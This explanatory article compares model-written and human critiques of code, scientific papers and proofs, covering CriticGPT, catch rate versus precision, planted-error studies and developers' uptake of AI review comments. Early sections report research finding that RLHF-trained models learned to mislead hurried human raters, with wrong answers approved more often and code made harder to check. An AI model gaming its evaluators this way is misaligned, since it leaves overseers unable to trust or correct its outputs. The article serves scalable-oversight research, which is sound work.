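# Head-to-head comparisons of model-written and human expert critiques

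## What is compared when models and people write critiques

In this research, a critique is a text that points out specific problems in a piece of work, such as a bug on a certain line of a program or a claim in a summary that the original passage does not support. Code reviewers, editors and journal referees have long written critiques. Language models can write them too, and a model trained or prompted to do so is called a critic model. Several groups of researchers have given the same work to critic models and to people, and measured whose critiques were better.

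### Why developers want critiques

AI developers care about these comparisons because they use human ratings to train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. Having people rate every answer would cost far too much, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The developer then adjusts the original model until the reward model scores its answers highly.

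No step in this procedure measures correctness directly. If a rater overlooks a bug, the buggy answer gets a good rating, the reward model learns to score answers like it highly, and further training makes such answers more common.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two small models of the time, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After RLHF, they approved the programs about 14 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The programs had become harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

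These raters were in a hurry, and the training reward for the programs came from a stand-in for human ratings (whether a program passed its two simplest tests). But the question-answering model was trained with a reward model that had learned from real human judgements, and raters still accepted more of its wrong answers after training. On questions it got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found that RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction but also made empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading true statements more frequent.

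As ChatGPT improved, its remaining mistakes became subtler and harder for its raters to spot. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives this as the reason for training CriticGPT, a critic model that points out bugs to raters.

Critic models are part of scalable oversight, a line of work on methods meant to let people judge AI output correctly when they could not do so unaided. The case for critiques rests on an assumption that Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*: checking a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. This seems right for many bugs, but less obviously so when the critique makes an obscure claim about an unfamiliar library, because the rater may be no better able to judge the critique than the code.

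### How a comparison runs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the code review study that introduced CriticGPT, used contractors, people whom an AI developer pays to write, label or rate text and who need not be specialists in the subject. Other studies use domain experts, who have professional training in the field of the work under review. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), for instance, had 45 scientists judge reviews of papers from their own subfields.

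Researchers first need work that contains errors. McAleese and colleagues used ChatGPT's answers to programming requests, choosing answers whose bugs had been recorded before anyone wrote a critique. Contractors had planted some of the bugs, and earlier raters had noticed the others during ordinary labelling. New scientific papers have no such record, so Kim and colleagues chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals for which the journal had published the referees' reports and the pre-review manuscript was public. Models could then read the same text as the referees. The researchers also blocked the publishers' websites in the models' search tool so that the models could not look up the reports.

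People and models seldom write their critiques under exactly the same conditions. In the code study, the contractors could run the program and consult manuals, and their median critique took about fifty minutes. The critic model was given the request and the answer, and it wrote comments attached to quoted lines of code. Kim and colleagues told their models to raise at most five criticisms per paper, while the referees had written as many as they liked, 8.8 on average.

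Next the researchers hide who wrote each critique (blind judging), so that a judge's opinion of language models, good or bad, doesn't affect the scores. In the code study, the judges, who came from the same pool of contractors, saw four critiques of one program side by side without their sources. The researchers also made sure that no contractor judged their own critiques in the evaluation. This was sensible because during data collection contractors had typically scored their own critiques higher than independent judges did.

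Blind judging hides the writers' names, but judges can still see their style. If a model always quotes a line and comments on it, while a person writes two loose sentences, judges may easily recognise the model after a few examples.

In the code study, judges used seven-point scales to rate whether each critique pointed out the known bug, missed any clear and severe problem, contained at least one nitpick (a true but trivial complaint), or contained at least one fake problem. They also rated, on the same scale, how concise the critique was and how good it was relative to the other three. The judges had a description of the known bug while rating.

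One result researchers compute from the forms is the preference rate, the share of paired comparisons in which judges rate one source's critique above the other's. They can compute the same kind of rate for any single question on the form. If one critique scores 1 for completeness and the other scores 2, the second counts as better on that question, however low both scores are. McAleese and colleagues compared scores this way because people rate more consistently within a set of critiques than across sets.

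### A good critique and a poor one

McAleese and colleagues illustrate their method with a very short program. A user has asked for a Python function that makes a list of *n* lists. ChatGPT's answer builds them with `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, which is correct. A contractor then plants a bug by changing that expression:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The new version looks like a tidier way to write the same thing, and at first it behaves like one. With *n* equal to 3 the function returns `[[], [], []]`, exactly as the user wanted. The trouble starts when someone uses the result:

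```python
rows = n_lists(3)
rows[0].append("x")
print(rows)   # [['x'], ['x'], ['x']]
```

The program added an item to one list, and the item appeared in all three. This happened because `[[]]` holds a single empty list, and multiplying it by *n* copies the reference to that list, not the list itself. An old page of Python's documentation describes this as a mistake newcomers often make. A rater who runs the function once and glances at the output will judge it correct.

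One critique in the illustration quotes `[[]] * n` and explains that the code makes several references to the same list, so editing one changes them all. A reader can confirm this in under a minute with the three lines above. Another critique quotes the first line of the function and complains that the name `n_lists` is not very descriptive. That may be right, but renaming the function would not fix the bug.

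Some critiques point out what a text leaves out. Saunders and colleagues describe a summary that placed a story in a medieval kingdom, when the story took place inside the video game Minecraft. The useful critique was that the summary should have mentioned the game. Omissions like this are harder to spot because there is no faulty line to quote.

### Catch rate and precision

The complaint about the function's name may well be true, so the two critiques would tie on a count of true statements but not on a count of known errors. Researchers therefore need at least two measures. Recall, here called the catch rate, and precision are a suitable pair long used in information retrieval.

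catch rate = known errors that the critique points out ÷ all known errors

precision = valid points in the critique ÷ all points in the critique

A false alarm, called a hallucinated problem in the code-review studies, is a point that reports a problem that does not exist. False alarms lower precision but do not change the catch rate.

In a hypothetical case, a program has ten known errors. A person reviews it and makes four points, all valid. A critic model makes twelve points, seven valid and five false alarms. Within each review, every valid point refers to a different known error.

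| | Points | Valid points | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 4 | 4/10 = 40% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Model | 12 | 7 | 7/10 = 70% | 7/12 ≈ 58% |

The model has a higher catch rate but lower precision than the person. Which critique is better depends on how it will be used. If an experienced programmer will check each point, the model's critique is probably better, because it reveals three extra errors for five wasted checks. If a hurried rater will believe whatever the critique contains, the model's critique will lead that rater to mark down sound code in five places.

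Whether the model or the person scores higher depends on how much weight precision gets relative to catch rate. The usual single measure is F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which puts the model ahead by 0.64 to 0.57. F1 weights them equally, but nothing in the problem requires that. When the same critiques are scored with F0.5, a common variant that gives precision more weight, the person leads by 0.77 to 0.60. The choice of weighting reflects how bad the analyst considers a false alarm.

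Real critic models differ in a similar way. On an automatic benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from their study of paper reviews, GPT-5.4 had higher precision than Claude Opus 4.5 (93.8% versus 75.5%) but lower recall (26.6% versus 38.4%).

The catch rate also depends on how complete the list of known errors is. If two of the model's seven valid points had concerned real bugs that nobody had recorded, its precision would stay at 58%, but its catch rate would drop to 50%. The model would be penalised for finding bugs that the people who drew up the list had missed.

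*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) says a critique of a video caption should be accurate, complete and constructive, meaning that it explains how to fix the fault. Accuracy and completeness roughly correspond to precision and catch rate, but neither formula covers constructiveness. A lenient judge would count "This function is wrong" as a valid point about `[[]] * n`, even though it wouldn't help anyone fix the code.

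### What to ask of any result

The planted bugs in the code study were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to catch, but contractors had invented them, so they may not resemble the mistakes a model makes by itself. The natural bugs were a model's own mistakes, but a person had already caught each of them, so the collection leaves out every bug that all the raters missed, and those are the bugs RLHF would reward.

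A claim that a model beat "humans" refers to a human baseline, meaning particular people who worked under particular conditions. McAleese and colleagues think that one could surely find people who would outperform their critic.

Judges agree much more on some questions than on others. The contractors in the code study agreed far more about whether a critique had caught a known bug than about whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem. Without a known bug to refer to, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Experts have the same difficulty. When two scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time, but on its significance, rated in three grades, only 59.9%. The experienced software engineers who labelled review comments for *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, described the job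 as complex and slow. A small gap between a model and a person on a question like significance deserves less trust than the same gap on catching a known bug.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) observes that the 2024 code study reports a preference or a comparison of whole critiques. The study's form recorded whether a critique contained at least one fake problem, not what share of its points were fake. On that measure, the hypothetical model above, with five fake problems among twelve points, would do as badly as a critic with one among twelve.

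The same word can also refer to different calculations. In the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, a point must be correct, significant and well supported to add to precision, so a correct but trivial point lowers the critic's precision. Recall is the share of the human referees' good criticisms that the model also raised, so finding a real flaw that every referee missed would not raise the model's recall.

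## How many known errors each critic catches

Contractors in the 2024 code study planted bugs both to train CriticGPT and to test it. The study used models from the GPT-4 family, which newer models have long since surpassed, but its method is still worth describing in detail because later tests rarely had people and models search the same code for the same bugs.

### How OpenAI made the bugs and trained the critic

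McAleese and colleagues took answers to real ChatGPT requests, kept those in which at least half the lines were Python, and removed everything except the largest block of code. In a step the researchers call tampering, a contractor then added a subtle bug to this code and described it as if they had caught it in a code review.

OpenAI gave contractors access to a critic model while they worked and asked them to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. If it caught the bug every time, they were to try a trickier one. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs still became noticeably harder for both the critic models and the research team to spot. The team replaced the critic twice while collecting the data, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

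The rule is milder than it sounds. Suppose the critic catches a particular bug in a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. Then

chance that the bug passes the check = 1 − *p*³

A bug that the critic catches half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing the check, and even one that it catches nine times out of ten has about a 27% chance. So the check mostly removed bugs that the critic caught almost every time.

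After planting the bug, the same contractor used the form described in the previous section to compare and rate four critiques of the tampered program, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. Rating these critiques is easier than judging critiques of an unfamiliar program, because the contractor already knew of at least one serious problem that a good critique should mention.

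The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF, applied to critiques instead of answers. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained the critic against it with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The critic was therefore rewarded for catching bugs only to the extent that contractors preferred critiques that caught them.

McAleese and colleagues also tried training critics only on comparisons between critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse, at least in automated evaluations where GPT-4 replaced the human judges. The researchers suspect that contractors disagreed too often when they had no known bug to refer to, and that the reward model therefore learned less from their ratings.

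CriticGPT also uses a search procedure when it writes. The program forces the model to begin by quoting a piece of the code, then samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces another quotation after each, and samples four continuations of each. Four rounds produce 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The program picks the one with the highest total of the reward model's score plus a bonus for every passage quoted. In the standard setting, the chosen critique comments on four passages on average. A bigger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms and nitpicks.

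### Planted bugs and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on planted bugs held back from training and on natural bugs. The natural bugs came from programs that a rater had scored poorly while pointing out a clear problem. Neither set provides a neutral comparison between people and models.

CriticGPT had an advantage on the planted bugs because it had trained mostly on bugs that the same contractors had invented by the same procedure. It also had a disadvantage, because contractors had screened the bugs against critic models and not against other people. This removed bugs that are easy for models but not ones that are easy for people. Prompted ChatGPT (the ordinary chatbot with an instruction to write a critique) had much of the same disadvantage without the special training. Its result is therefore better evidence on whether a model could beat the contractors without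 training on similar bugs.

The natural bugs favour people, since a person had already caught every one of them. They also suited CriticGPT less well, because in training it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. Without the search procedure, its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than those of prompted ChatGPT. However, OpenAI had trained that ChatGPT with far more data and compute, and CriticGPT did better than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

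Another worry is that planting a bug might leave traces that a model could learn to recognise without understanding the bug. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untouched code, and found that small models struggled while larger ones steadily improved. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A critic that relied on traces should have done badly on these programs, so the worry seems mostly unfounded.

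### What contractors and models caught

The human critics came from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could decline tasks but declined only 4%, typically because the text was not in English or the task was broken. They spent about fifty minutes on each critique, while Wen and colleagues gave their raters ten minutes for a program.

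Prompted ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught many more planted bugs than the human critics did, and CriticGPT caught the most. McAleese and colleagues published the catch rates as a bar chart without printed values, so the chart supports this ranking better than any precise estimate of the gaps.

The researchers read the human critiques to find out why people had done worse, and give three reasons, starting with the most important. Contractors wrote shorter reviews, with fewer comments than when they had a model's help. They sometimes lacked domain knowledge that a task required, for example about a particular Python library. Some of the planted bugs were also hard to spot.

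The first item on this list, short reviews, matters because McAleese and colleagues found throughout the project that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the known bug. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how much each critic wrote rather than how well each could find bugs. A contractor who stops after reporting one serious problem may well miss the planted bug if the program also contains another serious bug. Asking contractors for at least four comments might have narrowed the gap, though some of the comments would presumably have been weaker. That request would do little to help contractors who had never used the relevant library.

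McAleese and colleagues also estimated how the benefit of special training compares with that of a larger model. They trained critics of different sizes, the smallest with about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pre-training compute (the computation used to first train a model to predict text). Larger models missed fewer planted bugs. If the trend for prompted ChatGPT continued beyond GPT-4, a model would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT by size alone.

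The researchers call this estimate naive. It extends a curve past its last measured point and covers only CriticGPT without the search procedure, on planted bugs of the kind it had trained on. On natural bugs, this version had no such lead over ChatGPT, so the factor of 30 probably overstates how much the training improved bug-finding in general.

The same critics could not spot the bugs in failed solutions to hard competition problems. ChatGPT could solve these problems only after many attempts, while the critics wrote a single critique per program. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this imbalance in computation was the reason, but they did not test whether giving the critics more computation would help.

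### Planted errors in scientific papers

Medical researchers were testing human reviewers with planted errors long before language models could review papers. For *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (1998), Godlee et al. took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, a catch rate of 25%. No reviewer commented on more than five, according to the team's earlier summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*.

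The experiment tested whether reviews improve when reviewers don't know who the authors are, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made any difference to the number of weaknesses found, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger experiment with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The researchers planted nine major and five minor methodological errors in each of three papers. Some reviewers received face-to-face training or a self-teaching package, and the others received neither. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later paper on the failings of peer review.

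Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. They found 2.71 in the second paper and 3.0 in the third, and the training had only a slight effect. Reviewers took their time, with trained reviewers averaging about 117 minutes per paper and the others 109, according to a 2016 systematic review, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in the way a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. This suggests that reviewers who missed the serious errors saw less reason to reject. But a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw may also see little point in listing eight more. As with the contractors' short code reviews, a low catch rate doesn't prove that reviewers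 missed every error they left out.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine learning conference. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed each manuscript. The conference's submission deadline fell after both models' training data ended, so they could not have seen the papers or their reviews in training.

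Each planted error contradicted something else in the same paper. For example, an abstract might give a 2.5× speed-up where the results gave 2.25×, or the text might describe accuracy as falling with depth when the tables showed it rising. Alharbi left the contradicting evidence in place, so a careful reader could in principle find each error without outside knowledge. For nine of the errors, the only evidence was in a figure.

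The models detected 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review. Alharbi then added an instruction to check the numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, and to check claims about figures against the figures. Detection rose to only 22.2%, even though the instruction was a considerable hint, since these comparisons expose most of the planted errors.

Catch rates differed widely between types of error, which the averages don't show. Pixtral-Large caught about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08, while Qwen caught between a sixth and a little over a quarter. When the models received only the text, Pixtral-Large caught 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen caught 1%. Under the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any reversed trends, and both found fewer errors when they received the figures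 along with the text.

| Study | Critics | Planted errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee et al. | 221 reviewers for a medical journal | 8 in one paper | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | Reviewers for the *BMJ* | 9 major errors in each of three papers | 29%, 30% and 33% |
| Alharbi | Two language models | 145 across 55 papers | 12.1%, or 22.2% with the instruction to verify |

The table doesn't show that people are better at catching errors, because the people and the models read different papers with different errors. Nobody asked people to search for Alharbi's 145. A reviewer needs to know how a trial should work to spot biased randomisation, but only needs to compare two sentences several pages apart to spot that a 2.5× speed-up should be 2.25×. Human referees might skip that comparison too.

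The models were also far from the best available when the audit appeared in August 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest models could do at the time. Pixtral-Large proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged whether the reviews had detected the errors. Alharbi re-examined 63 of its judgements and agreed with 92.1% of them, which suggests that the scoring was broadly sound. But a model may be better at finding errors that it proposed itself, and re-examining the judgements cannot rule this out.

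### Newer models on real code

Tests of newer models on code mostly use bugs from the history of real projects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, CRBugBench, from pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other developers review before merging. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from a large company's private code. Each task contains one change and one bug that a developer later confirmed by fixing it.

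The model works as an agent that can search the project's files and run code. Nobody tells it that the change contains a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three language models decide by majority vote whether any finding matches the known bug. Yang and colleagues labelled 40 reviews themselves, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the vote. They usually report the catch rate for the agent's top five findings, which is reasonable because few developers would read fifty findings.

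The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the merge and 64.2% of those that developers had found only afterwards. It caught 71.9% overall, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier.

Yang and colleagues chose the bugs in a way that fixed the human score in advance, so these numbers are not a real head-to-head comparison. The original reviewers' catch rate is 100% for bugs found before the merge and zero for bugs found after it, because the first set includes only bugs a reviewer caught and the second only bugs that got past the review. Pooling the two halves would give people a score of 50%, which depends only on how many tasks of each kind the researchers included.

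The 64.2% figure still shows that an agent often finds bugs that the project's own developers missed in ordinary review, even though they presumably knew the code well. But some of those reviews may have been brief, so the agent might not beat a person told to spend an hour looking for bugs in the same change.

Training data could also have inflated the scores on public code. The tasks date from 2015 to 2026, so a model may have read some of the later bug reports or fixes. On the company's private code, which no model had seen in training, scores dropped by up to 25.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the bugs in the private code, many more of which were impossible to recognise from the changed lines alone. Across the benchmark, agents also did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code.

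Catch rates fall much further when the agent has to search a whole project. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had agents search 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. The agents were looking for 2,457 bugs that were already present on that date and that the maintainers fixed over the next eighteen months.

When the researchers asked an agent to audit an entire project, it found under 1% of these bugs. Splitting each project into small groups of files and starting a separate session for each raised the catch rate roughly tenfold. The best result was 20.8%, from GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort.

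The amount of code probably accounts for much of the difference between the two benchmarks. The median change in CRBugBench has 189 added or deleted lines, and the task directs the agent to them. The average PROBE project has 57,000 lines.

People again get a perfect score automatically, because PROBE lists only bugs that someone found and a maintainer fixed. Those people had eighteen months, and users may have found many of the bugs when something went wrong while they were running the program. The agents had at most three hours per group of files and had to find the bugs mainly by reading. The 20.8% also leaves out any real bugs the agents found that weren't on the list. A panel of language models, which largely agreed with a human grader, judged 84% of a sample of these unlisted findings to be real bugs.

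In PROBE, as in the CriticGPT study, critics that report more problems catch more of the known ones. The correlation between an agent's number of findings and its catch rate was 0.94. For GPT-5.6 Sol, raising the reasoning effort from low to high roughly doubled the findings, from 3,903 to 8,285, and increased the catch rate from 11.4% to 20.8%. It also raised the cost of a run from $276 to $1,185.

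### Verdicts on mathematical proofs

People and newer models have come closer to doing the same task on mathematical proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains more than 5,000 proofs that language models wrote and human evaluators marked correct or incorrect. The evaluators accepted 43% of the proofs, according to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), a paper on AI in mathematical research.

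In the corpus's own tests, people judged such proofs correctly 90.4% of the time (±2.6 percentage points), GPT-5 89.3% (±3.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.4% (±4.0). Taking the majority of five verdicts raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.8%. The margins are too wide to tell whether GPT-5 or the people were more accurate. They also imply about 490 human judgements but only about 300 by GPT-5, so the two probably did not judge exactly the same proofs.

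Accuracy differs from catch rate because it also counts the correct proofs that a judge accepts. If the proofs that GPT-5 judged had the same mix as the whole corpus, 57% of them were flawed. An accuracy of 89.3% would then mean a catch rate between about 81%, if all of GPT-5's mistakes were accepting flawed proofs, and 100%, if they were all rejecting correct ones. A verdict on the whole proof also counts as right when the judge rejects a flawed proof for a bad reason. *The Mathematician's Assistant* also reports that models were significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs.

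A smaller test in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) had GPT-5 judge 48 attempts at two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All the attempts contained critical errors, so accuracy was the same as the share of flawed proofs rejected. GPT-5 rejected 41 of them, or about 85%, and accepted seven. Someone who used it to pick out the correct proofs would therefore have ended up with seven flawed ones. Neither supplying a correct solution nor taking a majority vote over five verdicts fixed this.

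## False alarms and their trade-off with thoroughness

A critic can catch more errors by complaining about more things. A reviewer who objected to every line of a program would mention every bug in it, but the review would be useless. CriticGPT's longer critiques caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues saw the same pattern across models, with those that invented bugs more often also catching more real ones.

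Part of the reason is plain accumulation. Suppose each comment has a 10% chance of being a false alarm, independently of the others. For a critique with *n* comments,

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each comment has a 10% chance of describing a fake problem, independently of the others, the chance that a critique includes at least one fake problem is 10% with one comment, 34% with four and 57% with eight. The CriticGPT study measures whether a critique includes at least one fake problem, so longer critiques do much worse on it even though precision is 90% in every case.

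In practice, precision probably falls too as a critic makes more comments. A sensible critic starts with the problems it has the best evidence for, so each further comment tends to rest on weaker evidence. A program also contains a limited number of bugs, so a critic that keeps adding comments will eventually run out of real bugs to report.

### How often critics are wrong

On both planted and natural bugs, the contractors' critiques contained far fewer false alarms and nitpicks than the models' did. CriticGPT produced substantially fewer than prompted ChatGPT, and contractors who edited CriticGPT's output produced fewer than CriticGPT but more than people working alone. McAleese and colleagues still describe their model's rate of false alarms and nitpicks as quite high.

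The contractors' reviews were shorter and so had fewer chances to include false alarms. This must explain some of their advantage, but it is hard to say how much without a count of false alarms per comment.

One sample critique in the paper illustrates these errors. ChatGPT had written a function that should open only files inside the folder `/safedir`. The function checked whether the file's path started with that text. CriticGPT correctly flagged this as insecure, because a file in a folder called `/safedir_old` would pass the check. It also warned that opening files only for reading "could create unintended vulnerabilities", but the user had not asked for a function that writes to files, and read-only access is usually safer. McAleese and colleagues note that the critique overstates the severity of everything except the path check.

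The other sample concerns a short encryption program. CriticGPT objected to the name under which the program imported its encryption library. It also objected to the program discarding the authentication tag, a code that lets the recipient check whether anyone has altered the message. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of the comments describes a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which. The complaint about the tag looks sound. The complaint about the name is more doubtful, but it has some truth to it because an outdated library does use the same name. A rater who had never used the library would have to look this up to judge the comment.

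An older experiment comes closer to comparing people and a model on equal terms, because both did the same task. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) used 40 GPT-4-written programs that had failed their tests. Sixteen programmers explained what was wrong, with two assigned to each program. GPT-4 also wrote two explanations per program, so there were 80 from each side.

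The researchers read all 160 and marked those that were obviously inaccurate.

| | GPT-4 | Programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously inaccurate | 32 of 80 (40%) | 7 of 80 (9%) |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0 of 80 | 7 of 80 (9%) |
| Repairs that passed the tests | 33.3% | 52.6% |

For the last row, GPT-4 tried to repair each program 25 times using each explanation. These repairs are a useful check on the researchers' own reading of the explanations, which was cursory and would have missed subtle mistakes by both the programmers and GPT-4. The relative gap was widest on competition problems, where 14.7% of repairs succeeded with a programmer's explanation and 3.7% with GPT-4's.

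The programmers' expressions of doubt matter because they tell the reader which explanations to check first. GPT-4 was wrong much more often and never gave such a warning. (The seven uncertain explanations need not be the seven inaccurate ones.)

GPT-4 may have been at a disadvantage because it was explaining failures in its own programs, and the misunderstanding that caused a bug can also lead to a wrong explanation of it. Both GPT-4 and the human critics knew that the program had failed, so the experiment measured wrong diagnoses, not how often a critic reports bugs in correct code. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the experiment used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, but it shows that a model can give confident, inaccurate feedback even when the code has a real bug.

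### Choosing how long a critique should be

McAleese and colleagues controlled the trade-off without training a new critic for every setting. They used the search procedure described in the previous section, which they call Force Sampling Beam Search.

When the model tries to end its critique, the program removes the ending and forces another quotation, so a model that would have stopped after two comments also produces longer versions. The program then ranks the 28 candidates by this total:

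total = reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

The reward model's score already accounts for false alarms to some extent, because OpenAI had told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. The score therefore reflects one balance between these qualities, and the developer can shift that balance afterwards with the length modifier.

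In a hypothetical case, a program has four real bugs and the search has produced three candidates:

| Critique | Highlighted passages | What they contain | Reward-model score | Total, modifier 0.1 | Total, modifier 0.2 | Total, modifier 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 real bugs | 1.0 | **1.2** | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 4 | 3 real bugs, 1 nitpick | 0.7 | 1.1 | **1.5** | 2.3 |
| C | 6 | 4 real bugs, 1 nitpick, 1 false alarm | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | **2.4** |

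With the candidates and their scores fixed, the short, clean critique A wins at a modifier of 0.1. B overtakes it above 0.15, because B's two extra passages then add more than the 0.3 points it loses on the reward model's score. C, which reports all four bugs but also raises a false alarm, wins above 0.35.

McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier, which gave critiques with an average of two, three, four and five highlighted passages. They plotted how often each version beat other critiques on comprehensiveness against how often it beat them on avoiding false alarms and nitpicks. The four points form a Pareto curve, on which every gain in one quality comes with a loss in the other.

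The critic's training determined which balances between precision and thoroughness the search could reach. With the search, prompted ChatGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques, averaging four to seven passages, but no setting made them as precise as CriticGPT's. CriticGPT without the search had high precision but a lower catch rate.

The best point on the curve is the setting that leads to the best trained model, but McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting that is. To find it, OpenAI would have had to collect a separate set of ratings for each setting, train a model on each set and compare the models. The researchers call this prohibitively expensive.

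### What developers do with comments on real code

Many software projects now have AI tools comment on pull requests alongside human reviewers, which gives researchers a rough version of this experiment. They can look at what the developers did after receiving the comments.

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied AI tools that review code automatically on GitHub. They collected 4,486 AI comments from 51 projects and 1,166 human comments from the same projects and period. Two language models judged whether later changes to the file had addressed each comment, and their judgments matched human labels about 92% of the time on a sample of 150 comments. Developers had addressed 60% of the human comments, compared with between 0.9% and 19.2% of the comments from each of the four AI tools with enough data.

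False alarms explain only part of this gap. About 40% of the most popular tool's comments only summarised the code or gave advice too general to act on, compared with about 20% of the human comments. The best of the four tools was nearly as specific as the humans, but developers still addressed less than a fifth of its comments.

The models behind these tools are old now. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied newer tools that can plan a review and interact with the development environment, using data from 300 projects up to November 2025. Some review comments include replacement code that a developer can accept with a click. Developers adopted 56.5% of the replacements suggested by people and 16.6% of those suggested by AI tools. The gap was similar for suggestions about defects (53.7% against 16.7%).

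However, the AI tools made 88,011 suggestions, compared with 25,673 from people. Multiplying these totals by the adoption rates gives similar numbers of adopted suggestions, about 14,600 from the tools and 14,500 from people. But the tools also made more than 73,000 suggestions that developers did not adopt, compared with about 11,000 from people. This shows the trade-off between catch rate and precision on a large scale, although people and tools were not always reviewing the same code. Some of the "human" comments may also have been written with AI, since Zhong and colleagues could identify human reviewers only by account name.

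In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied why developers reject comments from CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, in 239 projects. Of the 31,073 comments that received a reply, developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to a discussion. The accepted share rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025.

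In 43.3% of the rejections, or about 24% of all comments with a reply, the developer said that the problem did not exist. In one case, CodeRabbit warned of an infinite loop and labelled it critical. The developer replied that the loop would stop because the server decides whether there is another page to load. A reviewer could not have learned this from the changed lines.

Another 42.0% of the rejected comments were valid but unwanted. One developer declined to add error handling because the code was a prototype. The remaining comments were redundant or out of scope.

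### Why uptake is an imperfect sign

The prototype did lack error handling, but a study that counts code changes would score the comment as a failure. Such cases are common. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers answered but did not adopt. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of them. In 24.0% the developer fixed the problem another way, and in 11.2% the developer claimed to have fixed it but the researchers found no matching change. So in about a third of these cases, the developer seems to have agreed there was a problem. The sample leaves out suggestions that nobody answered, and most AI comments get no answer.

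Uptake can also overstate how many comments are valid. A developer may make a harmless change because it is quicker than arguing. This probably raises uptake more for human reviewers than for AI tools, because a colleague who has asked for a change may hold up the merge until it is made, and ignoring a colleague is rude. Part of the gap between people and tools could therefore reflect social pressure rather than the quality of the comments, and none of these studies separates the two.

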